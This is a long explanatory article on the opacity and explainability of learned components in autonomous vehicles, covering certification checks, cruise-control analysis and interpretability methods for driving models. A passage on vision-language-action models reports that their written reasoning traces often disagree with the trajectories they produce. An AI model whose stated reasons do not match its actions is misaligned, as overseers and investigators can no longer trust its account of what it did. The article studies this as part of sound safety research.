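# Explainability and opacity of machine learning in autonomous systems: certification, run-time failure prediction and accident investigation

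## How a learned component differs from an engineered controller

Autonomous systems are vehicles, aircraft and robots that operate for long periods without a person steering them. Engineers used to write every rule these machines followed, but many of their parts now come from machine learning. Developers collect examples, such as street photographs with the pedestrians marked, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the examples well enough. A part made this way is called a learned component. It is usually a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons, and the adjusted numbers are called its weights.

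Nobody chooses the individual weights of a learned component, so nobody can look up why a weight has the value it has. This makes it harder for an assessor to judge before approval whether a system is acceptably safe, for a person or monitoring device to notice that a running system is about to fail, and for an investigator to find the cause of a crash. For decades, engineers did these jobs with machines whose behaviour they could derive from a design, and their methods rely on being able to do so.

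### A controller that an engineer can check on paper

Cruise control holds a car at a set speed. According to Caltech's *Cruise control*, it was introduced commercially in 1958 as an option on the Chrysler Imperial, and it works by sensing the car's speed, comparing it with the desired speed, and accelerating or decelerating. A common design is the proportional-integral (PI) controller, which sets the engine force by adding two terms. The proportional term is the present speed error times a gain, Kp. The integral term is the accumulated error times another gain, Ki, and it keeps growing until no steady error remains. Such controllers are widely used. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID, the same scheme with a third term for the error's rate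 of change.

The 1997 teaching page *Example: Modeling a Cruise Control System* supplies a simple car: mass m = 1000 kg and drag b = 50 N s/m, which means 50 newtons of resistance for each metre per second of speed. Newton's law then gives m dv/dt = u − bv, where v is the speed and u the engine force. With a PI controller attached, the response to any disturbance depends on the roots of one equation, the characteristic equation:

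m s² + (b + Kp) s + Ki = 0

Engineers call these roots the poles. A pole at p adds a term to the speed error that varies with time as e^(pt). If every pole has a negative real part, errors die away and the loop is stable. If any pole has a positive real part, some error grows. With Kp = 950 and Ki = 250, the equation becomes 1000s² + 1000s + 250 = 0, or s² + s + 0.25 = 0, which factors into (s + 0.5)² = 0. Both poles therefore lie at −0.5, and the loop is stable.

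The 950 comes from pole placement, the usual procedure, which Murray and Åström (2019) show in *Cruise control*. The engineer first decides where the poles should lie and then solves for the gains. Placing both poles at −0.5 requires b + Kp = 1000 and Ki = 250, and subtracting b from 1000 gives the 950. The teaching page's companion, *Example: Solution to the Cruise Control Problem Using PID control*, arrives at 800 and 40 by trial, to meet different targets. An outsider who doubts the 950 can redo the calculation.

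With 500 kg of passengers and luggage in the car, the equation becomes 1500s² + 1000s + 250 = 0, and the poles move to about −0.33 ± 0.24i. The loop is still stable because the real part is still negative, but the imaginary part means that the response now oscillates slightly. Algebra shows, without a test drive, that the loop is stable at every load, because a quadratic with three positive coefficients always has roots with negative real parts.

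Where a 4° slope begins, gravity pulls the 1000 kg car back with an extra 684 N. The model also predicts the size of the effect: the speed falls by at most 0.50 m/s, two seconds later, and then recovers. For the 1500 kg car, the largest drop is 0.70 m/s, after 2.6 seconds. Murray and Åström simulated a 4° hill with a fuller model that includes air drag and an engine torque curve, and the largest speed error stayed below 1 m/s. Their car and gains are different, so the agreement is only rough, but the one-line model gives the right order of magnitude.

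Two of the model's assumptions are false for any real car. It assumes that there is no delay between the command and the force, and that the engine can deliver any force. If the set speed is raised by 10 m/s, the controller immediately commands 9,500 N, which would accelerate a 1000 kg car at nearly 1 g. No ordinary engine can supply that. Murray and Åström show that when the throttle reaches its limit on a 6° hill, the integral term keeps accumulating an error that the engine cannot remove, and afterwards the controller pushes too hard for too long. Engineers call this windup, and a standard cure is to reset the integral term while the throttle is at its limit. Engineers can also calculate the effect of delay. The loop for the 1000 kg car tolerates about 1.4 seconds of it before oscillations start to grow. The model's predictions can therefore fail, but an engineer can list the assumptions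 behind them and work out what happens when each one is false.

### How assessors check conventional safety software

In a real car, the equation is implemented in code, along with much more code that decides when the controller may engage and when it must disengage. An assessor wants to know that all this code does what its designers intended and nothing else. Aviation has codified the checks for this in the most detail, and two of them are relevant here.

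One difference is traceability. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a link in both directions between requirements and code, so that developers can justify each line as the implementation of some requirement. For example, they can trace the requirement "Release the throttle when the driver brakes" to the lines that implement it, and trace those lines back to the requirement. They must explain or remove any line they can't trace to a requirement.

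The other is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code ran during testing. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the reasoning behind it. Passing tests written from the requirements shows that the intended functions are present, but not that unintended ones are absent, because engineers don't write tests for functions that nobody asked for. Coverage analysis finds code that never ran while every requirement was under test, and that code may contain an unintended function.

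Code coverage criteria differ in strictness. Suppose the cruise control must disengage when the expression "brake pressed or cancel button pressed" is true. Statement coverage only requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires the whole expression to be true in one test and false in another. Pressing only the brake in one test and nothing in the other satisfies it, but a program whose author forgot the cancel button would pass both tests. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap by requiring the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: brake alone, cancel alone and neither. Comparing each of the first two with the third shows the effect of a single condition.

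Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) can be achieved with as few as n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, the minimum for MC/DC is 37 tests, while trying every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or almost 22 years at a hundred tests per second. DO-178B, the aviation software standard that Hayhurst and colleagues explain, requires MC/DC for the most critical software. Its successor, DO-178C, keeps the same graded scheme, according to the test-tool vendor LDRA, and NASA lists comparable requirements in standards for cars and spacecraft.

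### Why both checks fail for a neural network

If the same car has a camera and must brake for pedestrians, the requirement is easy to write, but no one can refine it step by step into statements about pixels. Vidot and colleagues note a similar problem with runways, where no text or modelling technique can define every way a runway may look across weather, light and sensor bias. Developers therefore use millions of images instead, hoping that the images will complete the requirement.

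According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), linear models are easy to interpret but perform poorly on complex or high-dimensional problems, while neural networks work well on high-dimensional data. Camera images are high-dimensional, so a linear model could not replace a neural network that processes them.

Each neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Its output goes to neurons in the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for "pedestrian". No single weight can be matched to a requirement, because the same weight is used to compute the score for every image, with or without a pedestrian. A developer could also double one neuron's constant and incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing any of the network's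 outputs.

Conventional code can also meet the same requirement in different ways. Hayhurst and colleagues note that a requirement to double y may become `2 * y` in one engineer's program and `y + y` in another's. Either way, a reader can point to the line that does the doubling. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, aerospace industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer conclude that uninterpretable weights limit any direct trace between requirements and implementation.

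A neural network can achieve full structural coverage with very little testing. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. The code that runs a simple network is a short loop that repeats the same few statements for each neuron, and the only decision of any interest is whether the neuron's sum is below zero. One photograph will push some sums above zero and others below. That satisfies statement coverage, decision coverage and, since the decision has only one condition, MC/DC as well. However, the assessor has learned only how the network responds to that photograph. A thousand neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero outputs, and each combination can give a different formula for the network's output score.

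This removes the argument that the software has no unintended functions, which needed both requirements that list all the intended behaviour and coverage that exposes anything left over. The developer can still measure performance on images kept out of training. These figures are useful, but unlike the poles of the cruise control, they describe the conditions in the test images and extend to other conditions only so far as those are similar. The resemblance may need to be surprisingly close. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point to image classifiers that go wrong when someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Mathematical proof can rule out some failures of this type, typically for small changes around a given input, but no equation for the pedestrian detector has a term for rain as the cruise-control equation has one for m.

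### Fixed and repeatable, yet opaque

Delseny and colleagues, a working group of French industrial and research organisations, correctly write that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine that of a classical one. They also describe learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones as essentially deterministic. People often attribute the difficulty to randomness, but the word "stochastic" conflates several things that an assessor should distinguish.

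Training involves chance because the weights usually start from random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two training runs on the same data give two different networks. But Delseny and colleagues consider only learning that ends before the system enters service. The weights are then frozen, and the network is a fixed function from that point on. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". They report that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen in this way, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Initial US approvals will cover only frozen models.

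A network can output probabilities and still be deterministic. When it outputs a 90% probability of a pedestrian, it has computed the number 0.9, and it will compute 0.9 again from the same image. The randomness is in which images the car encounters.

A learned component does not always give the same output for the same input. Some models choose their output by a random draw, as text generators commonly do. Parallel processors may also add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding and occasionally alters a close decision. Engineers can control both by fixing the random seed and the order of arithmetic, if they make repeatability a requirement early enough.

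Repeatability is valuable because an investigator with the recorded camera image and the exact version of the network can run them again and get the output that preceded the crash. But the investigator could print out every weight and intermediate number, a complete and accurate record of how the network computed its score, and still not know whether it missed the pedestrian because of the wheelchair, the low sun or the hedge.

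### Opacity and the words around it

A component is opaque when people who need to know why it behaves as it does cannot find out. *How the machine "thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: a company may keep the workings secret, the person asking may lack the expertise to read them, or the system may be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

Secrecy, missing expertise and complexity call for different remedies. A contract or court order can lift secrecy, and hiring a specialist can make up for missing expertise, but neither does much about complexity. The cruise control in a production car is opaque to most drivers, who don't know control theory, and perhaps to rival manufacturers, who haven't seen the code, but not to the engineer who set its gains. The pedestrian detector is opaque even to the people who built it. It is useful to identify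 which source of opacity is present in a given case, because "the network is a black box" is a true statement about complexity that can also be used to cover for secrecy. A manufacturer may be unable to explain why a detector failed but still be able to hand over the training records and test results.

Explainability is a system's capacity, with whatever tools people apply to it, to give a particular person usable and correct information about how it produces its outputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, is close to this but adds that the information must have the right level of detail and come at the right time. Under both definitions, explainability depends on who needs the information, so an explanation that helps a developer may be useless to a pilot. Vidot and colleagues remark that classical software never needed a separate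 explainability property because requirements and traceability already made each line of code intelligible.

An interpretable model is one that a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree or the PI controller above. For more complex models, people use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the model's output after training. That account may be wrong about the model. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are enthusiastic about these methods, but warn in *Explainable AI* that post-hoc justifications can create a false sense of understanding, especially when they mimic human reasoning.

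Assessability is the extent to which an outside assessor can gather enough evidence to judge whether a system is acceptably safe. Explanation can contribute to it but is neither necessary nor sufficient. A network with three inputs, each confined to a narrow range, may be quite easy to assess by running it on a fine grid of input values, even if no one can explain what any of its weights does. An entirely interpretable controller is hard to assess if its maker will not release the test records.

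Much of the dispute about learned components in critical systems is over how far to insist on interpretable models. Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that high-stakes decisions should use them rather than rely on explanations of black boxes. McDermid and colleagues accept that interpretable models may be the only option where understanding the model is essential, but argue that such models are less powerful and may not do the job well. For driverless cars, they think it might be justifiable to use a more powerful model that still lets investigators analyse incidents afterwards. For the pedestrian detector, their position seems stronger than Rudin's, because an interpretable model that misses more pedestrians is a worse choice unless its transparency lets engineers find and remove more misses than the model adds.

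### Who needs an explanation, and when

McDermid and colleagues classify explanations by scope and timing. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. People may want either kind before, at the same time as, or after the output. The table follows this scheme but gives separate rows to the developer and the court, which McDermid and colleagues discuss mainly in their text.

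| Who | What they need to know | When | One output or whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the network relies on, and what to change | During development and after incidents | Both |
| Certifier | Whether the system is fit for approval, and whether the training data cover its intended use | Before deployment | Whole model, and the data |
| Operator | Whether to trust this output or take over | At the moment of the output | One output; for experts such as remote pilots, also the model |
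| Investigator | What caused this event, and whether it could happen again | After the event | Both |
| Court | Who is liable, and whether the event fits a pattern | After the event | Both, and the human decisions behind the model |

One of their examples shows how far these needs differ. A detector may mistake a life-size picture of a person in a bus advertisement for a pedestrian. Suppose a driverless car brakes hard for such a picture and the vehicle behind runs into it. The developer wants to know which features of the picture raised the detector's score, to collect better training examples. The certifier should have asked months earlier whether the data included such pictures and how often the detector raised false alarms. A safety driver on board had perhaps a second to react and needed to know only whether to override the brakes. The investigator needs the image, the score and the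 command that followed, and some idea of whether other buses will trigger the same response.

The court will want to know whether the developer's choices were reasonable. McDermid and colleagues note that, for safety reasons, a developer may well accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer real pedestrians. If that choice made the sudden braking more likely, no analysis of the network can show whether it was reasonable. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe but do not justify, so the justification has to come from people who can account for the decisions they took while building the system.

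McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 86.5% and 87.1%. However, an attribution method, which scores how much each input contributed to the output, gave age and gender almost no importance in one network and noticeably more in the other. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to ask about this difference. McDermid and colleagues caution that a score near zero does not prove that a network is free of bias. The comparison also assumes that the attribution scores accurately reflect how the networks use their inputs, which needs to be checked separately.

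They doubt that explanations given at the moment of action would be useful to the driver of an automated car, even if such explanations have value in theory. That seems right for emergencies, but it is less obvious for a handover with half a minute's notice. They also list understanding a request to take back control among the purposes an explanation might serve.

The scheme is based on its authors' experience with developers, industry and regulators. They did not survey the groups concerned, and they call for empirical work to confirm it. The scheme is most useful as a reason not to answer "is this system explainable?" until someone has specified who needs the explanation and by when.

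### Conventional systems can be opaque too

Real safety software is large, and parts of it are too complex for anyone to follow, so it would be unfair to compare a neural network only with a textbook cruise control. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five airborne units from 1995, all running software of the highest criticality. Of about 20,000 expressions, some 81% had a single condition, but six had more than 20, and two of those had between 36 and 76. If the conditions in either of those two are all independent, its truth table has at least 2^36 rows (about 69 billion), too many for a person to read.

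Source code does not fully describe how a conventional system works. The same tutorial quotes the observation that programmers of any non-trivial program almost always create structure that no one could determine from the top-level specification. It also cites an estimate that tests which reach every statement of the source may reach 75% or less of the machine-level statements that the compiler generates. If some of its engineers have left and a design document is lost, a conventional system can be as hard for an investigator to understand as a learned one.

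An engineered controller still differs from a learned component in that an engineer can come to understand it one step at a time. Vinuesa and colleagues observe that people understand many complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, through sequences of individually explainable steps, even though mastering the whole takes great expertise. The expression with 76 conditions can be understood this way. Each condition has a name, reads a known signal, and should have a requirement behind it. An engineer who doubts a condition can switch it while holding the others fixed and see whether the outcome changes as it should. If the conditions are independent, 77 tests may be enough to check them all. The work is tedious, and sometimes no one will pay for it, but it steadily reduces what is left to understand.

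A neural network also breaks down into steps, and these are even simpler, such as multiplications and additions. But understanding ten thousand of them doesn't reveal what the network takes for a pedestrian. Researchers have had partial success in finding larger, meaningful structures in the numbers that a network computes between input and output, but no specification requires such structures or defines what they should be.

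Most vehicles contain both kinds of component, and the boundary between them helps an engineer locate a fault. If the car with the camera fails to brake, an engineer with good records can use the conventional code to establish whether the brake controller responded correctly to the score it received. If it did, but the score was too low, the engineer has no design to read that would explain the score.

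## Producing an explanation of a model's output

Suppose a car is driven by an end-to-end model, a single network that maps camera images to a planned trajectory. The car approaches a crossing at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). Low sun shines into the camera, and a hedge partly hides a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. When the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the network still outputs a trajectory that continues forward. An engineer wants to find out what in the recorded frame led to that output.

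*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on driving and identifies five uses of explainable AI: designing interpretable models, imitating an opaque model with a simpler one, monitoring a running system, giving people extra explanations, and validating a model. McDermid and colleagues distinguish model-agnostic methods, which work on any kind of model, from model-specific ones, which depend on how the model is built. Model-agnostic methods usually require only the ability to run the model, while model-specific ones usually require its weights.

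### Maps of the pixels that influenced the output

Gradient saliency is one of the oldest explanation methods for images. The engineer picks one output number y, here the network's score for braking, and calculates ∂y/∂x for every pixel x. This derivative is the rate at which the score changes with the pixel's brightness. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, gives all the derivatives in one backward pass. Plotting the size of each derivative at its pixel's position produces a map of the image, which is usually speckled.

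Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives a smoother map because it works on a late layer instead of on the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map of the chosen layer and Z is the number of cells in it, Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight, the average gradient over its cells:

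αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

For example, two feature maps might have weights of 0.6 and −0.3. If their values in the cell that covers the pedestrian are 1.0 and 0.5, the weighted sum there is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. If their values in a cell that covers the hedge are 0.2 and 1.0, the sum is 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18, and the method sets that cell to zero because the sum is negative. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and overlays it as a heat map. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

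Saliency maps are hard to apply to a failure to brake, because they show the evidence for a score, and here the braking score is low. A blank patch over the pedestrian could mean that the network never detected a person, or that it did and something later cancelled the effect. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, describe a related problem in a driving model that scores its own candidate trajectories. Its traffic-light score is highest when the scene has no traffic light, so the image contains nothing for a map to highlight. They also point out that saliency shows where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. For example, a bright patch on the pedestrian's legs could mean that the network represents a person there, or only a dark vertical edge.

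For their own maps, they use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique from 2015. It passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to each unit's contribution. If two units contributed in a ratio of 3 to 1, for example, a score of 0.8 is split into 0.6 and 0.2. In one model, however, the convolutional layers produced strong highlights in the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

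Grad-CAM cannot be applied to every architecture. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) calls it architecturally inapplicable to the driving model tested, without giving a detailed reason. A likely reason is that such models process images with transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps, and build a trajectory in many steps instead of computing a single score. Developers have adapted Grad-CAM to some transformers, so an engineer has to check whether it can be applied to a particular model.

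### Shapley values

The engineer may already suspect the low sun and the hedge and want to know how much each contributed. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a result among the factors that produced it. The calculation needs the model's output for every combination of factors. Let v be the network's score for driving on, let A be the glare and B the hedge, and suppose that edited versions of the frame give these scores:

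| Glare (A) | Hedge (B) | Score for driving on |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Glare and a hedge together raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9, an increase of 0.8. Adding the glare to a clear frame raises the score by 0.4, and adding it to a frame that already has the hedge raises it by 0.6. The Shapley value of the glare is the average, 0.5. Adding the hedge raises the score by 0.2 in a clear frame and by 0.4 in a frame with glare, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8 because Shapley values always sum to the total change in the score. The increases from adding each factor alone sum to only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the method gives half of it to each.

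With n features, the method averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of features that do not contain i. Calculating the values for n features this way takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. For 20 features, that is about a million runs, or 29 hours at a tenth of a second each. Most people now use SHAP, a form of the method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It estimates the values from a sample of feature combinations or, for simple models such as decision trees, calculates them with a shortcut.

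The user also has to decide what it means to remove a feature. In the table, removing glare means substituting a convincing picture of the same crossing without it. The user could instead grey out the affected region or fill it with average pixel values. Each choice gives different scores and therefore different Shapley values.

Priyadershi and colleagues report that SHAP was the most common method in the 84 papers that Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed. In a pilot, Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways, such as fog and motion blur, and applied SHAP to a table of features describing each clip. They looked at silent failures, in which the end of the planned trajectory moved by more than a metre while the model's stated reasons stayed the same. In 52.9% of the matched cases, SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among the top five features. SHAP's rankings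 were limited by the underlying fit, which explained only about 12% of the variation in how far the trajectories moved.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that alters the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2018 as a way to explain a decision without opening the model. In one common formulation, a search algorithm looks for an input x′ that minimises

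d(x, x′) + λ (f(x′) − y′)²

where x is the original input, d measures the distance between the two inputs, y′ is the desired output and λ sets how strongly the search insists on reaching it. For a table of numbers, the result might be "the model would have braked if the measured speed had been 12 m/s instead of 14".

For images, the smallest change in pixel values is often noise too faint to see. Such a change satisfies the definition but does not help the engineer, who therefore limits the search to changes that a person would recognise. Suppose the network brakes when the score for driving on is below 0.5. In the table above, removing the hedge leaves the score at exactly 0.5, so the network still does not brake, but removing the glare lowers it to 0.3. The explanation is that the network would have braked for this frame without the glare.

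Engineers now make such edits with generative image models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this in three steps. An object detector lists what is in the scene, a vision-language model writes a plausible editing instruction, and an image editor carries it out. For example, the pipeline adds a pedestrian only where a crosswalk is visible. Speed history and route stay fixed, so any difference in the output comes from the image. In one scene, editing a green light to red changed the plan from driving ahead to a full stop.

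The quality of the edit affects the answer. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from camera frames and asked five people to rate three removal tools. The best scored 4.61 out of 5, probably because it also erased shadows, reflections and glare. If a removed car leaves its red tail-light glow on the road, a model can still respond to the glow. People corrected the object outlines by hand and discarded flawed results, and this labour likely costs more than running the model.

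### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels. Association questions are about what occurs together, for example how much later the cars in a fleet's records react to pedestrians when the sun is low. Intervention questions are about what would happen if someone changed one thing, for example how much earlier cars would react if engineers removed the glare. Counterfactual questions, in Pearl's sense, are about an event that has already happened, for example whether a car that hit a pedestrian would have stopped without the glare. Data that are enough to answer a question at one level are generally not enough to answer one at the next.

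A structural causal model can be used at all three levels. It consists of a directed graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable. Suppose engineers fit this equation to the fleet's records:

d = 40 − 15G − 12H + U

Here d is the distance in metres at which a car first reacts to a pedestrian. G is 1 if there is glare, H is 1 if something partly hides the pedestrian, and U stands for everything else about the scene and averages zero. The graph has arrows from G and H to d. It also has arrows from time of day to G and H, because the sun is often low at rush hour, when more parked vehicles hide people.

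If pedestrians are partly hidden in 60% of the low-sun cases and 20% of the others, low sun will be associated in the records with reactions that come 15 + 12 × 0.4 = 19.8 metres later on average. Removing the glare would reduce this delay by only 15 metres, because the other 4.8 come from pedestrians being hidden more often in low sun.

At 14 m/s, the car travels 7 metres during a half-second delay and 14 while braking at 7 m/s², so it needs 21 metres to stop. For partly hidden pedestrians in general, the model predicts that cars without glare would react at 40 − 12 = 28 metres, which is early enough. For the crash itself, the engineer first finds U from what happened. The equation predicts a reaction at 13 metres, but the car reacted at 3, so U was −10, perhaps because the pedestrian wore dark clothes. Setting G to 0 and keeping U at −10 gives 18 metres, so without the glare the car would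 still have hit the pedestrian, but at about 6.5 m/s instead of 14. This is consistent with the edited frame, in which the network brakes at 15 metres, too late to stop in time.

Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, Grad-CAM and text explanations at the level of association, and structural causal models at the two higher levels, intervention and counterfactuals. This seems right for causes in the world, such as what made the car crash, but it is too strict for the network alone. An engineer who edits a frame and runs the network again has intervened on its input. Because the frozen network has no hidden variables U, the result also shows what the network would have computed had it received the edited frame. Counterfactual explanations therefore reach the third level in this narrow sense, and Shapley values calculated from real edits are also based on interventions.

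The weak point of a structural causal model is its graph, which experts can draw or an algorithm can infer by testing which variables stay related when others are held fixed. In the pilot by Priyadershi and colleagues, the algorithm connected only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the trajectory, although a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed effects from all seven disturbances. With a looser statistical threshold, it also connected fog. The researchers attribute the missing connections to the statistical test, which missed small effects in sparse data. They also found no structural causal models in two surveys of explanation methods for driving, so there is little experience to draw on.

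*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) represents single driving scenes as causal graphs. In these graphs, a road user or object is active if removing it over the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it could become active through one physically possible move within half a second, and otherwise it is a distractor. For a car driving through a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, and a parked car may be a distractor. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the graphs, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid ones, mostly because the model had assigned the wrong causal status.

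### Concepts inside the network

An engineer with access to the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and output, can check whether they contain a concept such as "pedestrian in the path". The simplest tool is a probe, which Alain and Bengio described in 2016. The engineer runs a few thousand labelled frames through the network, stores the numbers from one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. If the classifier works on new frames, the layer contains the information. If a probe for the missed pedestrian succeeds at an early layer and fails at a late one, this suggests that the network encoded the pedestrian and then lost the information.

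Frames from one drive resemble each other, so a probe can score well by recognising the drive. Motzkus and Bernhard avoid this by keeping whole drives out of the probe's training data. A probe can only find concepts that someone has labelled, and it may find information that the network never uses.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because networks store more features than they have neurons. Sparse autoencoders address this problem and need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that turns the layer's numbers x into a list z, usually longer, in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds x as Dz, where D is a learned matrix. Training minimises the error ‖x − Dz‖², and a common rule keeps only the k largest entries of z. Each entry is called a feature. People look at the scenes that activate a feature most strongly and name it if they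 can, which relies only on association. They can then intervene on the network by setting the feature to zero or to its average, or by amplifying it, and run the remaining layers to see whether the output changes.

Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on two end-to-end driving models. In one, they found groups of features for intersections, straight roads and following another vehicle. Features for a car ahead also influenced the model's traffic-light score, apparently because cars often queue at lights. With the autoencoder in place, setting three suspicious features to zero raised the overall driving score on a standard benchmark from 0.496 to 0.593. The original model without the autoencoder scored 0.524. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, but the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so part of the gain came from driving more cautiously.

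Gagvani and colleagues studied a simpler planner that uses one camera. Groups of features in its last layer indicated whether the route went left, right or straight with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was trained without labels. This accuracy is less impressive because the route is one of the planner's inputs and feeds directly into the values they analysed. The camera image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

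Their test of braking is closer to the case at the crossing. They edited images to add a pedestrian, add a stop sign or turn a light red, and recorded which features responded. Then they amplified each feature and measured the change in braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, against about 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit explained only about 3% of the variation in braking. An engineer could use this procedure to find candidate features for "pedestrian", but should not expect most of them to control the brakes. All the tests used recorded drives, in which the model's output does not affect what happens next.

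Swann and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that control robot arms and could change an arm's trajectory by adjusting individual features, according to Gagvani and colleagues. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) extends the search for sparse features to driving world models, which predict how a traffic scene will develop.

### Models that output their reasons

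Vision-language-action models take images and text and output actions. Many also output a reasoning trace, a text that gives reasons for the action. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the basic design of a current example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo family. The model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then outputs a short trace called a Chain of Causation, followed by a trajectory of 64 points at ten per second. The developers trained it on traces that link each decision to evidence visible at the time. They criticise earlier datasets for vague causes such as "sunny weather" and for traces that drew on later parts of the video.

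To explain the missed pedestrian, an engineer would read the trace. Manalu and colleagues quote one that would fit this case: "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." It suggests that the network had not registered the pedestrian as relevant. If the trace had mentioned the pedestrian, the engineer would instead examine the step from the trace to the trajectory.

How a model's generated reasoning is connected to its trajectory depends on the architecture. In Alpamayo, a separate network called the action expert turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this network draws on everything the language model has stored, including the images, motion history and prompt as well as the reasoning trace. Information can therefore reach the trajectory without passing through the text. In ORION, the planner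 receives a special internal code instead of the text, and in OmniDrive, according to Manalu and colleagues, the planner does not use the generated reasoning. The text and the action can also disagree. Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying it would move left or right in 155 scenes, but its trajectory went to the stated side in only 71 of them.

A trace describes one scene in words and has no equations, so it does not show what would happen if something changed. Chembu and colleagues tested whether driving models can answer questions about such changes. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. They counted answers in an unreadable format as wrong, which may account for part of the shortfall. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model on which Alpamayo 1.5 is built, scored highest at 70.6%, so the driving training seems to have weakened this ability.

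Generating traces also takes computing time while the car is moving. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to complete a cycle, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) redesigns the reasoning stage to remove the main bottleneck. The models are growing too. NVIDIA says that Alpamayo 2 Super, which its *LLM Info* dates to 31 May 2026, has 34 billion parameters and takes input from up to seven cameras. The model outputs traces, trajectories and high-level decisions such as "yield" and "stop", according to Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Such decisions are easier to compare with the trajectory than free text is.

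### What access each method requires

| Method | What the user needs | Cost for one frame | Pearl's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM | Weights; for Grad-CAM, also feature maps laid out like the image | One forward and one backward pass | Association |
| Shapley values | Ability to run the model on changed inputs | Up to 2ⁿ runs for n features | Association; intervention on the network if the changes are real edits |
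| Counterfactual explanation | Ability to run the model, and a way to edit inputs | One run per edit, plus checking by hand | Counterfactual, for the network's output only |
| Structural causal model | Records of many drives, and a causal graph | Little once fitted | All three, if graph and equations are right |
| Probe | Internal numbers and labelled frames | Little once trained | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal numbers from many frames, and the ability to change them | Little once trained | Association; intervention on the network when someone changes a feature |
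| Reasoning trace | A model trained to produce one | Extra computation on every cycle | Association |

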